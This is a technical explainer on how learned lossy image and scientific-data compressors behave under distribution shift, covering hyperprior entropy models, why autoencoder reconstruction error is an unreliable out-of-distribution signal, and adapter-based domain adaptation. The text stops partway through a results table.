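# How learned lossy compressors fail on unfamiliar data, and whether uncertainty estimates can warn of it

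## How learned lossy compression works, and what changes when the data change

Lossy compression stores data in fewer bits than the original, but returns only an approximation of it. Photographs and streamed video depend on it. Scientific archives do too, because computing speed is growing faster than the capacity to write out and store results, according to *LATEC* (2026), a paper on compressing simulation output. A learned lossy compressor uses neural networks. An encoder turns the input into a compact set of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation from the latent. The networks learn what to keep from example data during training, instead of following rules written by engineers. A learned compressor for images is also called a learned codec.

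In 2025, the JPEG standards committee published the core of JPEG AI, which it describes as the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning. The committee reports bit rates about 30% lower than those of the best conventional standards at the same subjective quality. Its viewing tests support that figure for natural photographic content, but users will also compress screenshots, pathology slides and drawings. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs unlike any of it are called out-of-distribution.

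### One photograph through the codec

*Variational image compression with a scale hyperprior* (Ballé, Minnen and colleagues, 2018) described a design that almost all learned codecs still use in some form, according to *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (Hofer and Böhme, 2025). The encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, maps the pixels of a photograph, *x*, to a grid of real-valued latents, *y*. The codec then deliberately discards information by rounding each latent to the nearest integer, so 2.71 becomes 3.

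An arithmetic coder then converts the integers into bits, giving short codes to probable values and long codes to improbable ones. The entropy model supplies the probability of each value, and a value with probability *P* takes about −log₂ *P* bits. The sender and receiver must use identical probabilities, or the receiver cannot read the file.

One fixed set of probabilities would suit most images badly, because latent values tend to be large around edges and textures and near zero in a clear sky. Ballé and colleagues therefore added a second, smaller pair of networks, the hyperprior. Its encoder summarises how widely the latents vary in each part of the picture, and the codec rounds this summary and sends it first, using far less than 0.1 bits per pixel. From the summary, the sender and receiver both compute a standard deviation σ for each latent value. The probability of an integer *k*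 is then the area between *k* − ½ and *k* + ½ under a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, a latent value of 0 has probability 0.38 and takes 1.4 bits, while a value of 3 has probability 0.006 and takes 7.4 bits. If the hyperprior had predicted σ = 3, a latent value of 3 would need only 3.6 bits. An entropy model that predicts the wrong σ for an unfamiliar image therefore wastes space.

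The receiver first reads the summary and uses it to compute every σ. It then recovers the rounded latents exactly and feeds them to the decoder, which produces the reconstruction x̂. Entropy coding is lossless, so any difference between *x* and x̂ comes from the encoder, the rounding and the decoder.

### What training minimises, and what JPEG does instead

In the notation of Yang, Mandt and Theis (2022), in *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*, slightly simplified, training looks for the encoder *f*, decoder *g* and entropy model *P* that minimise

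L = R + λD, where R = E[−log₂ P(ŷ)] and D = E[d(x, x̂)],

with ŷ = round(f(x)) and x̂ = g(ŷ). R is the bit rate. D is the distortion, the measured difference *d* between original and reconstruction, often the mean squared error. The weight λ sets how many bits a gain in accuracy is worth, and most designs need a separately trained codec for each λ. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which blocks gradient descent, so Ballé and colleagues added uniform noise to the latents during training and went back to real rounding in use.

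The symbol E, which appears in both terms, stands for an average over the distribution of images. A codec uses the same weights for every image, and it cannot give every value a short code because making some codes shorter makes others longer. The sensible aim is therefore to do well on average. Nobody can write down the distribution of all images, so training averages over a sample instead. Ballé and colleagues used about a million images from the web and screened out heavily saturated ones to reduce the number that were not photographs.

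A kind of image that is missing from the training sample contributes nothing to R or D, so the objective is the same whether the codec compresses it well or badly. Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning Compression*, formalise this problem as one in which training minimises expected distortion under one distribution, but the data in use may come from an unknown, shifted version of it. Their compressor for handwritten digits badly distorted digits that they had only rotated or added noise to. A learned codec can still work on new data, because networks often generalise well beyond their training examples, but the objective does not guarantee that it will.

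Unlike a learned compressor, JPEG applies the same transform to every image, whether it is a photograph or a circuit diagram. The standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), specifies that the encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, from its average brightness to its finest detail. The encoder then divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantization table, which applications can choose for themselves, rounds it, and entropy-codes the result. The decoder runs the inverse steps.

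JPEG's transform is also exactly invertible. Apart from optional colour subsampling, the loss in JPEG comes from rounding, which can change a coefficient by no more than half the step set in the table, whatever the picture shows. A learned encoder and decoder have no such limit. The decoder approximately undoes the encoder on images like the training images. On other images, the encoder may map two visibly different pictures to nearly the same latent, or the decoder may receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Yang and colleagues point out that JPEG also implies a probability model, in which neighbouring blocks are almost independent, and images that break its assumptions take more bits. However, JPEG's assumptions are few, and anyone can read them in the standard.

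### Three relatives of the image codec

Scientists apply the same architecture to simulation and weather data. *Can Deep Neural Networks Improve Compression of Very Large Scientific Data?* (Alhumaidi and Skiadopoulos, 2026) describes CRA5, a codec with a hyperprior that shrank about 226 terabytes of the ERA5 global weather archive to roughly 0.7 terabytes, a factor of about 322. CRA5 minimises average distortion but does not guarantee a maximum error at any grid point. According to *LATEC*, research groups often train a new autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input) for each scientific dataset or domain, whereas the established compressors that guarantee a maximum error need no such training.

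Other groups join the autoencoder to a predictor network, which forecasts the next state of a system. In *Lost in Latent Space* (Rozet, Ohana and colleagues, 2025), the encoder reduces a simulated gas flow on a 512 × 512 grid with five quantities per point to a latent of 16 × 16 × 64 numbers, one eightieth as many. The predictor then advances the latent step by step, taking its own output as its next input, and the decoder turns the results back into physical fields at the end. Because the latent has a fixed size, an unfamiliar state can increase the error but not the storage needed. Alhumaidi and Skiadopoulos instead compare each of their predictor's forecasts with the true data and store only a rounded version of the difference, so a bad forecast takes more bits but the error stays within a set limit.

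Reconstructing an image from a shortened magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is similar to decoding a compressed one, although MRI has no encoder. To shorten a scan, the machine records only some of the measurements needed for a full image, and a network estimates the rest. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) classes this as an ill-posed inverse problem. Many images fit the same measurements, and which one the network produces depends on what it learned from its training data. This dependence grows as the number of measurements falls. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* cites an evaluation of one network in which all images were fit for general diagnostic use at fourfold acceleration, compared with 62% at eightfold and 3% at twelvefold.

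### Three kinds of shift

A corruption degrades an image without changing the scene it shows. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, applied 15 corruptions, including snow, blur and sensor-like noise, to two standard sets of test photographs, with five levels of severity for each corruption. It is not obvious whether a codec should reproduce the corrupted input or the clean photograph underneath. The researchers measured the reconstruction's distance from each separately. A codec that smooths away noise scores badly against the corrupted input but may score well against the clean photograph.

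A new domain changes the subject matter of the images, which may have no defects. In *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation for Learned Image Compression*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four learned codecs on pixel art, screen content, lunar craters, video games and pathology slides. All four matched or beat VTM, the reference software for the conventional H.266 standard, on natural photographs, but most fell behind it on the other five kinds of image.

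Physical data can change character even when the governing equations stay the same. In flow past an obstacle, the usual example, the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, largely determines whether the wake is steady, sheds vortices at regular intervals or breaks up into turbulence. *Differentiable Autoencoding Neural Operator for Interpretable and Integrable Latent Space Modeling* (2025) reports a model that carries over to Reynolds numbers outside its training range, but notes that the old and new values all lay well within the regime of regular vortex shedding. This is a much milder test than a new physical regime. Training on a wide range of Reynolds numbers can also increase error. In *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes* (2026), one autoencoder shared across several Reynolds numbers had an error floor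 about three times that of an autoencoder for a single regime, and enlarging the latent from 24 to 32 numbers did not lower it.

Real cases mix these kinds of shift. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, lists these sources of shift: changes in the scanner, the scanning protocol, the patient population, the body part and which measurements the machine skips.

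### Measures of quality and of detection

The most common measure of image accuracy is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For images with pixel values from 0 to 255, it equals 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE), in decibels, where MSE is the mean squared error. An MSE of 65 gives 30 dB. Cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB, and halving it adds about 3 dB.

PSNR reduces the error across a whole picture to one number, so codecs with the same PSNR can make quite different errors. Lieberman and colleagues found that some such codecs made errors in fine detail and others in broad structure. Using a measure closer to human vision does not fully solve this problem. When Ballé and colleagues trained a codec on MS-SSIM, an index that models how people perceive contrast, it preserved detail in grass but blurred the lettering on the side of an aeroplane.

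Any codec can raise its PSNR by using more bits, so a fair comparison has to hold either PSNR or bit rate fixed. BD-rate is the average percentage difference in bit rate between two codecs at equal quality, and a negative value means the codec being tested uses fewer bits. After Zhang and colleagues adapted one of their four codecs with 25 examples of pixel art, its BD-rate against the unadapted version was −27.85%, meaning it needed about 28% fewer bits on average for the same quality.

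ROC-AUC measures how well a warning score separates out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones. For a score meant to be higher on out-of-distribution inputs, it is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than guessing. ROC-AUC does not measure the size of the reconstruction error.

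### Unusual, wrong, and how wrong

People who want a warning system for a learned compressor may be asking whether the input is unusual, whether the reconstruction is wrong, or how wrong it is. Researchers easily move from one of these questions to another, even though the answers can conflict.

An input that is unusual compared with the training data may still be reconstructed very well. Three of the codecs that Lieberman and colleagues tested rebuilt photographs with a glass-blur effect more accurately than clean ones, with PSNR reaching about 48 dB, compared with about 42 dB for the clean photographs. This is presumably because the blur had already removed the fine detail that is hardest to compress. Error also need not grow with distance from the training data. In *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers* (2026), forecasts in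 an autoencoder's latent space did not get steadily worse as the Reynolds number moved away from the values used to build the model.

Learned compressors can also fail on ordinary images. Hofer and Böhme collected 18,019 miscompressions, reconstruction errors that change the meaning of an image detail, from ordinary benchmark photographs. In one of them, a museum visitor's purple bag turned blue. Because nothing about the photograph was unusual, even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not have flagged it.

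Whether a reconstruction counts as wrong depends on the size of the error and on how much error the user can tolerate. An error of half a degree in a temperature field may be harmless in one analysis and ruinous in another, and the blue bag matters only to someone who needs to identify the bag. An evaluation can instead report the error as a number, such as the mean squared error or the largest error at any point, and let each user compare it with their own tolerance. A high ROC-AUC for detecting unusual inputs does not show how large the reconstruction error is or how much error is acceptable.

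Measuring the compression error exactly requires the original, which the sender has. Before sending anything, it can run the decoder on its own compressed file and subtract the result from the input. This requires no statistical inference, but it does take computing power, which may be scarce. Lieberman and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover, which has a battery, a narrow link to Earth and few Martian images to train on.

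The receiver can only estimate the error from the bits, the decoder and any available information about the training data. It is also less able than the sender to judge whether the input was unusual, because the encoder may have mapped a strange input to an ordinary-looking latent. Human viewers also have trouble spotting errors. Hofer and Böhme observe that learned reconstructions tend to look clean, without the visible artefacts that make people distrust a bad JPEG. Their trained labelers could check for errors against the uncompressed image, which the receiver does not have.

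Once a sender deletes the original after compression, they can no longer measure the reconstruction error, just as the receiver can't. In some systems, nobody ever has the original. A latent predictor forecasts states that no one has simulated, and a fast MRI scan never records the full image. Researchers can measure the error on test cases by running the full simulation or taking the full scan, but for a new forecast or patient they can only estimate it.

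## When reconstruction error grows away from the training data, and when it does not

A receiver without the original might try to estimate the reconstruction error from how far the input lay from the training data. Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual inputs, have the original, so they can measure the error and treat the input as familiar if the error is small. *ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) describes this use of the error as long established. Both inferences assume that error grows with distance from the training data. In the simplest autoencoder, it grows in some directions and not at all in others, and much of the trouble with larger networks is a version of this problem.

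### The linear case

A linear autoencoder uses one matrix to turn the input into the latent and another to turn the latent into a reconstruction. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) starts from an old result that if training reaches the lowest possible mean squared error, the network keeps the same directions as principal component analysis (PCA). These are the directions along which the training data vary most, and the network discards everything along the others.

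Write P for the projection onto the kept directions, Q = I − P for the projection onto the dropped ones, and μ for the training mean. The reconstruction is x̂ = μ + P(x − μ), so the error is

x − x̂ = Q(x − μ).

Now suppose that the data in use have a different mean μ′ and a different covariance matrix Σ′, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The error splits into Q(x − μ′) + Q(μ′ − μ). Over the new data Q(x − μ′) averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes on squaring, and the expected error is

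E‖x − x̂‖² = tr(QΣ′) + ‖Q(μ′ − μ)‖².

The trace, tr(QΣ′), is the variance of the new data along the dropped directions. The other term is the squared distance the mean has moved along them. The kept directions do not enter the formula.

Suppose data have three uncorrelated coordinates with training variances of 9, 4 and 0.25, and a compressor keeps only the first two. The error on data like the training data is 0.25. If the mean then moves by 3 along the dropped axis, the error rises to 0.25 + 3² = 9.25, 37 times as much. If the mean instead moves by 30 along the axis with variance 9, the error stays at 0.25, even though this shift is ten times as long and also larger in standard deviations (ten against six). A shift can also reduce the error. If the variance along the dropped axis falls to 0.1, the new data are reconstructed more accurately than the training data, much as some codecs reconstructed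 glass-blurred photographs better than clean ones.

A shift along a kept axis may still make the file larger, even though the error stays the same. If the entropy model assumes a fixed standard deviation of 3 for that latent, typical values take about 3.6 bits and a value of 30 takes about 74. This is one reason to look at likelihood scores as well as error.

Bouman and Heskes base a proof on the same geometry. As a point moves outwards from the edge of the training data while staying in the kept subspace, its distance from every training point grows without limit, but its error stays at zero. In the example above, with the training mean at the origin, the point (1000, 0, 0) would look more normal than almost any training point, judged by reconstruction error.

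A shift in a random direction would almost never stay within the kept subspace. With 784 pixels and 16 kept directions, on average only 16/784, or 2%, of its squared length lies in that subspace, and the other 98% becomes error. But real shifts are not random. An unfamiliar photograph still has the edges and smooth areas that a network trained on photographs learns to keep.

### Networks made of linear pieces

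Most autoencoders use nonlinear units, commonly the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For any given input some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern holds, the whole network amounts to one matrix Γ and one constant vector B. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses this to bound the error:

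‖x − (Γx + B)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ ‖x‖ + ‖B‖.

Γ and B differ between regions of input space, but within each region the upper bound on the error rises with ‖x‖, the size of the input. Small inputs therefore tend to have small errors, whether or not they are familiar. In the extreme case, an autoencoder without constant terms reconstructs an all-zero image perfectly, regardless of its training data.

The inequality only bounds the error from above, so it does not support Zhou's further conclusion that the error becomes arbitrarily large as the input grows. In the linear example, ‖I − Γ‖ equals 1, so the upper bound grows without limit, but the error stays constant as the input moves along a kept axis.

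The effect on small inputs mattered a great deal in Zhou's experiments. The autoencoder rebuilt features that a classifier had extracted from an image, and classifiers tend to produce weaker features on images unlike their training data. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data and cropped scenes from another collection as the unfamiliar data, plain error gave a ROC-AUC of 0.075, far worse than guessing. Dividing the error by the magnitude of the feature vector raised it to 0.981. A low mean squared error on a dim photograph or a weak physical field can mislead for the same reason, since the error may be small in absolute terms but large relative to the signal.

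Far from the training data, ReLU networks can behave like the linear example. Bouman and Heskes suggest that this is because only a few units are active at the edge of the data, and no unit switches on or off further out in the same direction, so the network is a single linear map from there on. They trained tiny autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. In one case the error there was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly prevented such low error outside the data. But when the data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network had a band of low error in the gap between them.

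### Error follows the slope of the density

That gap between clusters has an explanation, which comes from the theory of denoising autoencoders. These receive an input with noise added and learn to return the clean version. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that if the noise has a small variance σ², the best possible reconstruction r(x) satisfies

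r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇ log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability density of the training data. The gradient ∇ log p(x) points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The reconstruction therefore moves the input a little way uphill, and the squared error is about σ⁴ times the squared steepness of the hill.

If the data form a single bell-shaped cloud, an ideal denoising autoencoder's error grows with distance from the center, because log p gets steeper farther out. With the earlier variances of 9, 4 and 0.25, the average squared error on the training distribution is 1/9 + 1/4 + 1/0.25, or about 4.4, in units of σ⁴. The shift of 30 along the widest axis adds (30/9)² ≈ 11, and the shift of 3 along the narrowest adds (3/0.25)² = 144. Both shifts raise the error because the autoencoder has no bottleneck and drops no axis.

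Between two separate clusters of training data, there is a point where the density is low but its slope is zero, so the reconstruction error is close to zero there too. Alain and Bengio trained an autoencoder on points along a spiral and found that the error was low both on the spiral and halfway between its arms. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review from the same year, concludes that low reconstruction error does not imply high estimated probability. Durasov and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio in support of reading the error as a likelihood, but the theorem they cite only relates the error to how fast the log-probability changes, and that change can be slow even where the probability is very low.

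The theorem also needs very small noise, unlimited capacity and plenty of data. With small noise, a real network is trained on no examples far from the data, and Alain and Bengio show one whose corrections there fail to point back towards the spiral. The result does not carry over directly to image codecs either, since their training usually adds noise to the latents and not to the pixels. Alain and Bengio expect similar behaviour from regularised autoencoders in general, meaning those whose training penalises sensitivity to the input, but they give only an informal argument.

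### A measured rise

Reconstruction error often grows with distance from the training data. In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) wanted a machine for slaughterhouse tasks to detect when it needed help. They trained an autoencoder on point clouds (sets of 3D surface measurements) and found that the further a new sample's latent lay from the nearest training latent, the larger its reconstruction error tended to be. They propose setting a cutoff on this distance according to how much error a user can accept. Gaussian processes, a statistical method for prediction, use a similar idea of distance to calculate their error bars.

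This relation would be useful to a receiver, which has the latent, but the evidence for it is thin. Philipsen and Moeslund plot the trend without giving a correlation coefficient, and they report that the new samples were distributed very much like the old ones. The trend therefore mostly describes sparse regions within familiar data. It is reasonable to expect error to rise as training examples become sparser, but extending that trend to a different kind of data requires a further assumption.

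### Outliers that come back well

The best-known counterexamples use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained each autoencoder on a single digit and then tested it on all ten. One trained only on zeros, with 16 numbers in its latent, reconstructed some clearly different digits more accurately than at least 48% of the zeros in the test set.

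These were exceptions for that network, whose reconstruction error separated zeros from other digits with a ROC-AUC of 0.979 across the whole test set. Other networks did much worse; one trained on twos, with 64 latent numbers, reached only 0.696.

Denouden and colleagues suspected that such outliers lie close to the surface that the decoder can reproduce, but on a part of it far from any training example. That is the shift of 30 along a kept axis again. Their remedy adds a term for distance in latent space, the Mahalanobis distance

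D(z) = √((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)),

where z is the latent of the new input, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the training latents. It measures distance from the centre in standard deviations and allows for correlations. They divided this distance and the reconstruction error each by its own spread on held-out familiar data and added the two. For the network trained on twos, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.696 to 0.937. The remedy usually helped but not always. For a network trained on fives with only two latent numbers, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.920 to 0.802.

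The linear example shows the limits of this remedy for a receiver. With the third axis dropped, a shift of 30 along the widest axis puts the new latent mean at a Mahalanobis distance of 10, which raises an alarm even though the reconstruction is unharmed. A shift of 3 along the dropped axis multiplies the reconstruction error by 37 but goes undetected because the latent distance is 0. The sender can combine both terms, but a receiver has only the latent, so it can detect a harmful shift only if that shift also moves the latents, as seems to have happened for Philipsen and Moeslund.

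Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, found larger failures, and with quite ordinary outliers. They trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and used its reconstruction error to detect other kinds of image. The ROC-AUC for plain grey squares was 0.006, which means the autoencoder nearly always reconstructed a grey square with less error than a photograph. The ROC-AUC was 0.175 for house numbers photographed from the street and a perfect 1.0 for random noise, which has hardly any of the structure that the network keeps.

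A network can reconstruct unfamiliar images well partly because simple images are easy to rebuild. Yoon and colleagues give two other reasons. When the training data form several clusters, error can also be low between them, and a network that has learned strokes and curves can assemble them into shapes it never saw. The researchers trained networks on nine of the ten digits and tested whether reconstruction error could identify the missing one. Guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and the result was 0.131 when the missing digit was 1 and 0.537 when it was 9. A network trained on all ten digits scored 0.523 at spotting digits with the top or bottom half blanked out.

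Low reconstruction error on unfamiliar data is mostly good for compression. If a codec trained on photographs reproduces a grey square almost perfectly, the user gets a good copy. Research on anomaly detection counts the same result as a failure because the aim there is to detect the square. The sender can still measure the error, but a small error does not show that the input was familiar. This matters if the next step is a predictor network or another model trained on the same data.

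A receiver should worry more when an unfamiliar input produces a plausible output. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, fed images of random pixels to 19 autoencoders trained on MNIST, each with a different latent size. Those with small latents often returned something that looked like a digit, and the digit varied between training runs. The sender would measure a huge error, but the receiver would see only a plausible digit. They also looked at how each network stretches small changes around an input, and inferred that the latents of these images could be quite unlike those of real digits even when the output looked right. A check on the latents might therefore catch some of these cases, although they did not test one.

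### How large the latent should be

An autoencoder whose latent is as large as its input can learn to copy any input, and its reconstruction error then gives no indication of whether the input is familiar. Shrinking the latent helps only up to a point. The table shows how well reconstruction error alone separated familiar digits from unfamiliar ones.

| Numbers in the latent | Trained on all digits but 9 (Yoon and colleagues) | Trained on 0 only (Denouden and colleagues) | Trained on 2 only (Denouden and colleagues) |
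|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.948 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.983 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.989 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.979 | 0.827 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.957 | 0.738 |
| 64 | 0.506 | 0.944 | 0.696 |
| 128 | 0.546 | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 256 | 0.556 | 0.954 | 0.699 |

*ROC-AUC of reconstruction error on MNIST.*

The best size is 4 or 8 in every column, and other sizes do anywhere from slightly to much worse. Denouden and colleagues also tested networks trained on ones, for which size made almost no difference, and the ROC-AUC was at least 0.998 at every size. Choosing a good size requires outliers to test on, but nobody knows in advance what outliers will appear in use.

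Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, offer a geometric account of why both extremes fail. Suppose the training data consist of two groups, each lying along its own line through the origin. A linear network that reproduces both lines must also reproduce the plane they span, including points that belong to neither group. Yamaç and colleagues call the resulting failure to detect outliers "join blindness". A network with too little capacity tends to keep only what the groups share, so it reconstructs even familiar data badly. A nonlinear network could in principle reproduce the two lines without the plane, but ordinary training does not push it to, because it rewards only accuracy on the lines.

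A codec's bit rate does not correspond directly to its latent size, because a codec can have many latents and use few bits to encode them. Still, capacity has a similar effect. A compressor with more of it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs better, so its error is less useful for recognising them.

### What work since 2025 adds

Earlier papers had mostly reported that autoencoders sometimes rebuild outliers and then proposed a fix. Bouman and Heskes asked how far the method can be trusted. Besides the proof for linear networks, they trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with just two latent numbers, far too few to copy every input. They picked a point in latent space away from the training data, decoded it into an image, and fed that image back in. The image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every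 training image.

The contrast is startling, but the decoder produced the test image, and such images are the most likely to be reconstructed well when they are encoded and decoded again. The experiment shows that badly misjudged inputs exist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in real data. Yoon and colleagues' results on grey squares and house numbers are better evidence of how often they do.

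The failures were also erratic, which may be the more troubling finding for anyone deploying such a detector. They depended on the random seed and on the choice of digits. In some runs, areas of falsely low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that the next version of the same network will pass. Bouman and Heskes add that, without examples of the anomalies a network will face, nobody can accurately judge in advance whether it will fail.

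The problem also occurs outside toy datasets. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) wanted to find unusual sprays of particles that might contain dark matter in collisions at CERN. On simulated data, a standard autoencoder trained on ordinary sprays failed because it rebuilt the unusual ones too well. The collaboration therefore extended the normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues, which assigns high probability to inputs with low reconstruction error. During training, it searches for inputs that the network rebuilds well and raises the error on those that the training data do not support. The original method raised the ROC-AUC for grey squares from 0.006 to 0.963, and for a missing digit 1 from 0.131 to 0.919. The CMS version measures how far the inputs found by the search differ from the training data and trains the network to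 reduce that difference. The collaboration reports stable training and strong detection across a wide range of hypothetical signals.

In a related method, Yamaç and colleagues perturb familiar inputs and train the network to return something close to the clean version and at a set distance from the perturbed one. The method improved detection on standard benchmarks, but its guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the perturbations reach.

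These remedies are counterproductive for a compressor because they work by making the network worse at reconstructing unfamiliar data. That doesn't matter for a detector, but a compressor would return a more damaged file in the cases where it is already most at risk. A team that wants both a reliable alarm and good reconstructions would do better to train a separate detector and run it alongside the codec, though this adds computation for the sender.

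Plain reconstruction error is still used as a baseline, but with more modest claims. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. It includes an autoencoder among its detectors but warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. Bouman and Heskes recommend that users at least search their own network for unfamiliar inputs that it reconstructs too well. A simple grid search is enough for a network with two latent numbers. An image codec has thousands, so the search becomes an optimisation problem, and failing to find such inputs would not prove that none exist.

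## Images from unfamiliar domains

The autoencoders in the digit experiments had fixed-size latents, so unfamiliar data could worsen only their reconstructions. An image codec can also use more bits on unfamiliar images, because its entropy model may assign long codes to the latent values of a screenshot or a comic.

### The cost of wrong probabilities

Suppose a latent value *k* occurs with probability P(k), but the entropy model assumes Q(k). The value takes −log₂ Q(k) bits, so the average cost is

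Σ P(k) × (−log₂ Q(k)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

The entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(k) log₂ P(k), is the average number of bits per value needed to encode the values using the true probabilities P. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/Q(k)), is the average number of extra bits per value needed when the code uses Q instead. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

For bell curves centred on zero, the waste depends only on *r*, the true standard deviation divided by the assumed one, as long as the rounding is fine compared with both:

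KL ≈ (r² − 1)/(2 ln 2) − log₂ r bits.

If the latents' standard deviation is twice what the entropy model assumes, each value takes an average of 1.16 extra bits. If it is three times as large, the excess is about 4.2 bits, and if it is half as large, 0.46 bits. Too wide an assumed spread makes the codes for common values only slightly longer, but the waste is greater when the assumed spread is too narrow, because values that occur often then get very long codes.

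Some of the growth in a file comes from higher entropy in the latents themselves. Doubling their spread adds 2.16 bits per latent, but one of those bits is added entropy, so a perfect entropy model would save only 1.16. A simple image, such as a plain grey square, has so little entropy that its file can be small even when the probabilities are badly wrong, which makes file size an unreliable warning.

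The hyperprior's summary of how much the latents vary ought to limit the waste, but the hyperprior learned from the same training images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Image Compression with Distribution Regularization*, trace the waste to two places. The codec encodes the summary, *z*, with fixed probabilities that no longer fit. The network that turns *z* into a bell curve for each latent in *y* then gets the curves wrong as well. The two amounts add up:

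waste = KL(P(z)‖Q(z)) + E[KL(P(y|z)‖Q(y|z))].

Chen and colleagues also count the extra bits used to encode information that the summary and the latents share, but these extra bits also occur with familiar images. Their argument shows that wrong probabilities must waste bits, but it doesn't show how many.

With a lossless codec, a mismatch can only lengthen the file, because the reconstruction is always exact. *LUMI* (2026), which uses language models to compress images, compares DLPR, a learned lossless codec, with the conventional JPEG XL. DLPR took 2% fewer bits on Kodak, a standard set of 24 photographs, and 6% fewer on pathology slides, but 16% more on a third collection. However, one version of LUMI took slightly fewer bits than JPEG XL on all three collections, even though each test used a collection missing from its training data.

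### Outlines in channels that should be empty

Zhang and colleagues looked inside four lossy codecs, Cheng2020, ELIC, TCM and MLIC++, to find out why they compress unfamiliar images poorly. All four had been trained on photographs. The researchers collected 150 images from each of the five unfamiliar domains and set aside 100 of each for testing. They report the codecs' losses relative to H.266 in charts but not in tables.

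Tsubota, Akutsu and Aizawa (2022), in *Universal Deep Image Compression via Content-Adaptive Optimization with Adapters*, report such losses for the WACNN codec on other kinds of artwork. At equal quality, WACNN needed 6.3% fewer bits than H.266 on photographs, but 11.6% more on comics, 14.5% more on line drawings and 25.3% more on vector art. These losses would be enough to rule out a codec chosen mainly for its efficiency, but they are small compared with the gap between old and new standards. On the same vector art, JPEG needed nearly eight times as many bits as H.266.

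The comparisons may even favor the learned codecs. *LC3EM* (2026), a paper on codecs fitted to single images, tests H.266 on screenshots and anime in an additional configuration that better reflects what the standard can do with computer-generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe their setting only as intra coding, the ordinary mode for still images.

To explain the losses, Zhang and colleagues examined the 320 channels of ELIC's latent, each of which is a grid of values covering the whole picture. Earlier work had found that the channels behave roughly like the frequency bands of a conventional transform. For a photograph, a few channels carry most of the energy and encode broad, smooth structure, while most of the others are nearly empty.

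The researchers sorted the channels by energy and decoded one group at a time, with the rest set to zero. They then subtracted the decoder's output for an all-zero latent to isolate that group's contribution. The low-energy channels contributed almost nothing to photographs, but they produced recognisable outlines of pixel art and screenshots. Such images are full of hard edges, which contain a lot of high-frequency detail, and the encoder had spread that detail over channels it normally leaves almost unused.

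Suppose the entropy model assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 for one of these channels. If that is correct, nearly 99% of the values round to zero, and the average is 0.11 bits per value. If hard edges double the standard deviation to 0.4, about 21% of the values round to something other than zero, and each of those takes at least 7.3 bits. The average rises to 1.57 bits, 14 times as much. Even with a perfect entropy model, the average would be 0.96 bits, so correcting the probabilities would save only 0.61. Most of the increase comes from the extra information in the encoder's output.

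### Twenty-five examples as a test of the explanation

If scattered information is the problem, gathering it back into the usual channels should help. Zhang and colleagues froze each codec and inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, into its encoder and decoder. An adapter replaces the channel values at each position with weighted mixtures of those values. At first it leaves the values unchanged, so the codec starts with its original behaviour. Other adapters make limited corrections to the entropy model.

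For each domain, the adapters were trained on 20 images and validated on another 5. The savings in the table are BD-rates measured against the same codec before adaptation, not against H.266.

| Codec | Parameters sent, as a share of the codec | Pixel art | Screen content | Craters | Games | Pathology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | 1.17% | −27.9% | −31.1% | −19.1% | −14.2% | −18.5% | −22.2% |
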